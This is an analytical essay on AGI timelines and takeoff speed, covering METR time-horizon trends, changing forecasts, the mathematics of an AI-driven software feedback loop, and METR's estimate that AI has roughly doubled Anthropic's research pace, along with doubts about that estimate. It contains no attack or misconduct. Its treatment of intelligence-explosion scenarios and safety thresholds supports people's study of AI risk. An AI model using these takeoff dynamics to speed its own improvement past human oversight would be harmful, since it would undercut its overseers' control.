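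Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Over that period it doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Progress seemed to have sped up in 2024, but they couldn't tell whether this would last.

The faster pace did last. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

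Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast stretch would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing power. Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. No slowdown had come by November 2026, though one could still come in 2027.

Extending the trend from o3's 110 minutes, with the horizon doubling every seven months, gives about 12 hours for November 2026. Doubling every four months, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions as a possibility for 2024, gives about 49 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, so the first extrapolation was too low and the second too high, each by roughly a factor of two.

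That is good accuracy for a forecast 19 months ahead, but the choice of pace matters more over longer periods. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026.

| Horizon | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Kwa and colleagues had expected the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so the recent pace would beat their whole range.

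The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

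ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR reports.

### Why no horizon clearly corresponds to AGI

To turn this trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon AGI would need. There is no agreed way to do this.

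Part of the difficulty comes from METR's tasks, which are self-contained problems that a computer can mark. The times METR records for humans are also closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers to fix problems in METR's software. So an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

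Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In January, one of the measure's creators reported for METR (2026) that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Another difficulty is that the usual horizon is the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, but some work isn't worth automating unless AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR would need around 300 very different tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon, and its original set had only 170 in total. METR can measure an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in the first study.

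And AGI may not have a finite horizon. If an AI can do everything people can, there is no task length at which it starts to fail more often than they do. The trend would then have to curve upwards and eventually become vertical, but nobody knows when. According to the same METR researcher, changing a single input in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an AC from 2028 to 2050. That input sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before.

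A fairly short horizon might also be enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Ajeya Cotra pointed out that people divide most year-long projects into smaller jobs. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some AIs might manage the project while others did the pieces, and together they could finish a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it up. Kokotajlo, by contrast, assumed until early 2026 that an AC would need an 80% horizon of three years. Three years of work is about 75 times as long as 80 hours, or just over six doublings, which would take almost two years at the recent pace and more than three and a half at the old one.

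METR's November tests also included work that depends on judgement. The models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for predicting when a SAR will arrive, because choosing a research direction is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

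### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually complete record of its authors' median dates for AGI, which goes back to 2018 and continues in its later updates. The entries for April 2026 are approximate because the group said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
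|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland started out much more sceptical of short timelines, and in 2021 he suspected that people in AI safety were biased towards them. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on a benchmark of maths problems and another of exam questions. He moved his median forecast from 2060 to 2050.

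In December 2025, the group's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. This shift came more from changes to the model than from new evidence about AI. With Lifland's inputs, the shift was five years. The group attributed about two of those years to assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. It attributed the rest in roughly equal parts to expecting slower growth in chips and staff, counting the computing power that experiments need, and revising other inputs.

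Some of these changes corrected errors. In the old model, software improvements in effect didn't get harder to find, and a bug made AI speed up research too early.

Three months later, in April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its forecasts in the other direction. Kokotajlo's median for an AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

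**August 2026.** The group had become less willing to rely on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods, one based on AI company revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI's help. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was already 2, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of about 20. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts an AC in May 2028.

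This avoids having to guess what horizon an AC needs, but nobody has measured uplift at AI companies well. Some figures come from surveys of the companies' own employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for confidence. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them by judgement, so they weren't fully independent. The group's timelines became only slightly shorter.

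In November 2026, less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and all the authors concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

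In December 2025, the group's biggest cut was to its estimate of how much AI helps research before it can do all the coding. If METR is right, that change made the forecast worse, even though it was well reasoned.

The AI 2027 scenario has held up better than its authors' changes of mind might suggest. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that progress on the things they could measure was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

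The average combines accurate predictions with some that were too high and others that were too low. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenBrain would earn $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by first grouping related predictions and 75–84% by counting each prediction separately.

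Until November, the speed-up of AI research was well behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues now think it is five months ahead, but much of that change comes from a new estimate by METR. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

These forecasters know the subject well, publish their methods and correct their mistakes in public. But between April 2025 and January 2026, their medians moved later by about three and four years. By November 2026, they had moved most or all of the way back. A person who chose an employer or a policy based on these medians could have changed course twice in 19 months.

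### Dates that have come due

A few people gave dates for AGI decades ago. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and later changed this to 2040. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it by 2029. Since 2001 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of it by 2028. All three started from estimates of the brain's computing power.

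The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates seem accurate because they are close to what many forecasters expect now, but those forecasters could be wrong too. Moravec's first date is the only one of these that has passed, and it was wrong. More recent forecasts can't be checked yet. At the end of 2025, a combination of forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold gave even odds of AGI by 2030.

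The survey of 421 people suggests that how well forecasters predict benchmark scores doesn't show whose AGI forecasts to trust. About half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI found that this half predicted 2025's benchmark results about as well as those who expected such machines later. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores imply about AGI. Ege Erdil and Lifland, for example, differ less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how close high scores would bring us to AGI.

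This leaves a large gap in the evidence for claim (a). Forecasters can often predict scores, revenue and time horizons a year or two ahead to within a factor of two or three, though not isolated breakthroughs such as the Navier–Stokes proof. But they haven't shown that they can tell which score, revenue or time horizon marks the start of the critical period.

### Correcting for past errors

If most forecasters have expected progress to be too slow, moving their forecasts earlier can correct some of their mistakes. Todd says he often forecast a rate between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, when the faster one was right. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb much sooner than it seems. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

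Cotra's experience suggests that forecasters can correct too much. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That estimate convinced her that she had been far too conservative, and she guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. That figure is based on different tasks, and the year isn't over, but her original forecast looks much closer than the correction.

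Applying the same correction to every forecast would be worse. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 overestimated the wait for a famous maths proof by a factor of about 17. In 2023, other researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task in 24 years. Dividing that wait by 17 gives early 2025, when AI was nowhere near that capable.

The bad forecasts are also weaker evidence of a consistent bias than their number suggests. Most of them cover the same two years, and scores in maths and programming rise together when models become better at reasoning, so a dozen forecasts that missed the same acceleration are closer to one mistake than to twelve. If progress slows, the next forecasts could overestimate it.

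Forecasts from superforecasters and academics have been too slow, while those from company leaders and *AI 2027* have been mostly too fast. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that the best time horizon might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours. A sensible correction would therefore move the superforecasters' dates earlier and the company leaders' dates later. This narrows the disagreement a little, but the range still includes both 2027 and the late 2030s.

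For claim (a), this record shows that the academic surveys' medians aren't a good reason to ignore today's leaders. Researchers whose forecast for a maths proof was decades off give little assurance that AGI is decades away. But the record doesn't establish that the critical period will start before the ranking of developers changes. A forecaster could accept all of it and still have a distribution nearly as wide as Ord's.

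Some better tests are coming soon. Anthropic predicted powerful AI, close to what others call AGI, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says this prediction will probably be clearly wrong by mid-2027. By the end of 2027 it should also be clearer whether Lifland and colleagues were right about the SAR, unless companies deliberately slow down first. But people deciding which developer to back may not be able to wait that long, because if Lifland and colleagues are right, the critical period will already have begun.

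## Whether takeoff speed can be calculated or measured

Today's leaders will probably still be in front in 2027. But even if AI takes over AI research that year, a head start of a few months matters little unless AI then improves very quickly, which is claim (b). Some researchers try to calculate how fast AI would improve once it did all the research. Others measure how much AI already speeds up research.

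### How the feedback loop works

Suppose AI does all of a company's AI research, and the company gets no more chips. The company can still improve its software, meaning the algorithms that train and run its models. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AIs to search for the next improvement.

Each software improvement is usually harder to find than the last. How much harder depends on the returns to software research, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple cumulative effort to double efficiency.

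Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work, which halves the time. So each doubling changes the time to the next by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When *r* is exactly 1, the extra researchers make up for the harder problems, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. The doublings speed up when *r* is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes three months and shows ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

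| *r* | Change in time per doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 14 months | 74 months |
| 1 | None | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 4 days | 10 months |

Raising *r* from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the total from about six years to a year and a half. An error in the starting speed matters less. If the first doubling takes six months instead of three, every total in the table doubles, but the order and the shape stay the same.

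The equation can't hold forever. At *r* = 1.2, it implies infinitely many doublings in a little over 27 months, and no software can become infinitely efficient. So *r* has to fall at some point, and the timing matters. If *r* drops from 1.2 to 0.8 after the fifth doubling, all ten doublings take about 28 months, almost the same as if *r* had been 1 throughout.

### Estimates of *r*

One way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. Ege Erdil and other researchers at Epoch AI did this in 2024 for several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for some others, with wide margins of error.

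Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) uses a median of 1.2 for the moment when AI takes over all AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take under eight months at the top of that range and about 4,500 years at the bottom. Nobody expects it to take 4,500 years, because companies would keep adding chips. At the bottom of the range, then, the loop contributes almost nothing, and the pace depends on the supply of chips.

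Davidson and Houlden combined *r* with guesses about the initial speed-up and the limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time. A tenfold speed-up, which many arguments for a decisive lead assume, is therefore possible but well above their median estimate.

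The range is hard to narrow because nobody has a good measure of research effort. Suppose software efficiency doubles one and a half times a year. If cumulative effort doubles 1.25 times a year, *r* is 1.2, and if it doubles about 1.9 times a year, *r* is 0.8. Companies don't publish figures precise enough to tell the two cases apart. Researchers also disagree about whether to count a company's whole staff, only its most talented staff, or its staff together with the chips they use for experiments.

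### Could a shortage of chips block the loop?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need computing power. The loop described above multiplies the researchers but not the chips.

A common way to allow for this is the Cobb–Douglas equation, which economists use to combine two inputs:

research effort = labour^a × computing power^(1 − a)

Here *a* is the weight of labour. If *a* is one half, quadrupling labour while computing power stays fixed only doubles the effort. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2, rather than above 1. With *r* = 1.2, ten doublings take about 105 months instead of 19.

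Better software can also make AI researchers more skilled, as well as more numerous, which calls for a correction in the other direction. If each doubling of efficiency quadruples the useful labour, this exactly offsets a weight of one half, and ten doublings again take 19 months. Some estimates of *r* already include part of these effects, so two authors who give the same number may mean different things.

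In the Cobb–Douglas equation, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Many economists doubt that this holds in practice. A bakery can make more bread by hiring bakers only until every oven is in use. If AI research works like this, its pace has a ceiling that only more chips can raise.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, labour can replace chips well enough to keep the loop going, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits progress. One version of their model gave about 2.6, while the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave roughly zero. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on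 whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR has measured how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, though nobody can yet observe a company where AI has fully automated research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

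The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let METR include models the company never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
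|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

In Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR summarizes the main result by saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

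The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated the abilities of the company's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including their models would hide some real progress.

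METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed estimate of AI's share.

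AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it said it was removing details that could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Readers would need these facts to estimate *r* or judge the 80% figure. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

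METR disclosed some reasons to be cautious about its judgement. The team was not unanimous. One member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Still, the outside evaluators learned more than the public did. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed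 the company's early-warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it may be speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra estimates the speedup is around tenfold.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Since training compute has not been growing faster, algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. To double the overall rate of progress, they now have to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of it, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. She uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

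Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas equation that gives labour and computing power equal weight. If computing power stays fixed, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI then has to add more and more labour to maintain the new pace, so the uplift must be greater after several months of fast progress than at the start. This raises Cotra's estimate to "maybe" tenfold, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

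Cotra compares tenfold labour in this sense to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many employees would usually add less, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

The squaring step is sensitive to the weight given to labour. The table shows the uplift needed at different weights, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

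| Weight of labour | Uplift needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Uplift needed for three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

A high uplift is therefore less alarming than it sounds. If Anthropic has ten times the labour but has only doubled its pace, a shortage of computing power is already wasting much of the extra labour. If labour and computing power have equal weight, another tenfold increase in labour would speed up algorithmic progress about another threefold. If the weight of labour is 0.7, today's uplift is probably much smaller, but each future increase in labour will speed up progress more.

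Anthropic has promised to watch for this kind of acceleration. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### Does a doubling mean that an explosion is coming?

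An AI system could take over AI research soon without setting off an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps getting faster without extra chips. In his response to METR's findings, Davidson treats these as separate questions. He updated strongly on the first and only moderately on the second, because the loop has to be strong enough at three stages:

- Better AI has to provide much more research labour.
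- The extra labour has to produce more useful research, even though experiments need chips.
- The extra research has to produce better AI.

The link between better AI and more labour has the best evidence, and Davidson now considers this link much stronger than he used to. A moderate rise in benchmark scores seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour.

He changed his view about chips less. If extra labour has roughly doubled the pace while computing power grew no faster than before, the strictest bottleneck theories are wrong, because they imply that labour alone could hardly have helped. But progress could still hit a limit at three or five times the old pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers might not discover them until their companies can afford bigger training runs.

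He updated even less on the last link. Some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which turned out to give large gains for the effort invested. That suggests *r* is a little higher than he thought. But the more of the acceleration AI's labour caused, the less of it unexpectedly good returns can explain.

Davidson concludes that an explosion "still could go either way", and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. A three-month lead would then equal six to nine months of progress at the old pace, which is useful but far less than the decades that separated the two armies in the Gulf War.

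### A result almost nobody had predicted

Few forecasters had expected anything like METR's result so early. In the pilot survey *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts put the chance that progress would be three times as fast by 2029 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

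The AI Futures Project's model also did badly. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group.

When a measurement is that surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose someone had believed the 4%, and that METR had an 80% chance of reporting this much acceleration if it was real and a 15% chance of reporting it by mistake if it wasn't. After reading the findings, this person should still put the chance that the acceleration is real at only about 18%. To reach 50%, they would need to put the chance of such a mistake at about 3%.

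Lifland and colleagues moved much further than this. They had good reason not to take the 4% literally, because it came from one model whose inputs they had chosen by judgement, and a failed prediction is evidence that the model left something out. They have looked for the fault but have not reached any strong conclusions.

The forecasters have also kept using the model by discarding every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimate. This is a reasonable way to update, but the few simulations that remain may match for the wrong reasons. If the model leaves out the real cause of the acceleration, filtering the simulations can't add it. The results are also sensitive to the filter. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast date for a SAR moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

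Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised. He changed his views only slightly, because people at the leading companies had been warning for some time that AI was speeding up their work. He notes that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks forecasters who changed their minds a lot should have listened to these warnings sooner.

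### How the acceleration could be smaller than it looks

Benchmarks may be a poor guide to progress. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or another AI can mark. Companies can train models for these tasks directly, so scores could rise twice as fast while the models' judgement improves at the old rate. METR also notes that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of its benchmarks.

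Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration in four measures of AI progress. Three showed one, but the fourth, an index based on unusual machine-learning problems, did not. Even if only programming progress accelerated, it could still speed up the loop of AI improving AI, because programming is a large part of AI research. But AI also has to choose good experiments, and benchmarks provide little evidence of how fast that skill is improving.

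OpenAI and Anthropic have both published another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before any further training. It doesn't solve the problem because it leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, and if most of the acceleration happened there, the loss curve would not show it.

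Anthropic may simply have caught up with a change that OpenAI made earlier. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index then began to rise by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. nostalgebraist argues in a discussion thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic sped up later, roughly doubling its pace in late 2025. If AI agents had doubled the whole industry's pace again, the best models should now be improving at four times the original pace, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

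This is a serious alternative because it explains the timing without assuming any help from AI researchers. More models on the same faster trend can't refute it, since it also predicts that the faster pace will last. METR's answer is presumably in the redacted evidence about why progress is still fast. The public can test the theory only by seeing whether Anthropic's progress speeds up again.

A similar effect appears in the companies' revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have raised the combined growth rate even if neither company's own rate had increased.

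Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, so part of the improvement could come from a single increase in size that the company can't repeat every year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) tests this by redrawing METR's graph. A jump at Mythos followed by a rise 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well. A jump alone doesn't fit, because later unreleased models kept improving at the faster pace. According to METR, overall training compute grew no faster than before, which also counts against this explanation.

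But METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't cover the chips that researchers use for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. He uses an equation from Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55. If the number of chips for experiments stays on its old trend, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 7.4 times as much labour. If it grows by the same factor as labour, tripling the pace takes only three times as much labour and three times as many chips.

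On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The account also weakens Cotra's estimate, because she assumes that the supply of chips for experiments grew no faster than before. AI may still have started the process by making the extra chips worth buying. But a company can't keep moving chips from other uses to experiments forever, so this part of the acceleration won't continue in a takeoff with fixed computing power. Tadepalli thinks this favours rules that limit the computing power companies use for research.

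People may overstate how much AI speeds them up if they count only the tasks where it helped or forget the time they spent checking its work. Anthropic's employees said in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But the figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models are far better now, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

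An earlier Anthropic staff survey had similar problems. The company used it in February to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR (2026) thought it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The company was using the survey to argue that AI was not dangerously capable, so bad self-reports don't always exaggerate the speed-up.

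Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since more code isn't always better code. Anthropic's staff also reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained why he thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as letting every employee do everything four times as fast. He said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it was.

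If AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it should be helping OpenAI almost as much, because OpenAI's models are not far behind. OpenAI published data on its research in November. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the charts as showing that researchers' use of AI coding tools has risen by about 900% since July, and that each contributor now changes about eight times as much code. But the number of experiments per researcher has almost stopped rising.

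Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion. A shortage of chips could produce the same result, with AI writing more and more code while researchers wait for computers to run it. Other explanations are less damaging to the case for fast takeoff. Researchers may be running larger experiments, or AI may be helping them skip the ones that would have failed. A count of experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, but if it stays flat through 2027 and OpenAI's models don't improve any faster, the chip shortage explanation will be much more plausible.

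### What the next models could reveal

These doubts overlap, and together they don't show that nothing has changed. Benchmark tuning would mean the true speed-up is smaller. The late arrival of reasoning models and the extra chips would leave its size unchanged but mean that AI caused less of it. Only the size of the speed-up matters for a developer's lead today, but its cause matters a great deal for takeoff, because only the part that comes from AI's own work can contribute to the feedback loop.

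The clearest sign of a strong loop would be the pace doubling again without a matching increase in chips. On METR's trend, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. On 4 December 2026, the company revealed that an unreleased model had scored 186.3. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) compares this with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. The 6.9-point gap equals about three months of progress at 29 points a year.

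A commenter in the same thread calculated that the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have produced a score of 185 by mid-November, so the new model is roughly on a steady trend. That fits a company that sped up once and then held its new pace, whatever the cause. It doesn't rule out a loop that is only beginning to accelerate, because both would produce nearly the same score over a few weeks. At a steady 29 points a year, Anthropic's best internal model would reach about 215 in December 2027. If the pace doubled again at the start of 2027, it would reach about 244.

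## Whether today's leader will still lead when it matters

In December 2026 the best public model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but one company has rarely held first place for long. Claim (c) is true for Anthropic only if it also leads when AI begins to do most AI research, which could be next year or much later.

### Who has been in front

The table uses scores from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which covers models released since the start of 2023. Each row is a change of leader, up to 1 September 2026. The margin in months is the margin in points divided by the average pace of progress at the time (6 points a year before reasoning models, 14 since).

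| Date | New leader | Model | Margin over best rival | Time in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | No comparable rival in the data | 11.6 months |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.6 months | 1.3 months |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 months | 2.4 months |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.4 months | 2.8 months |
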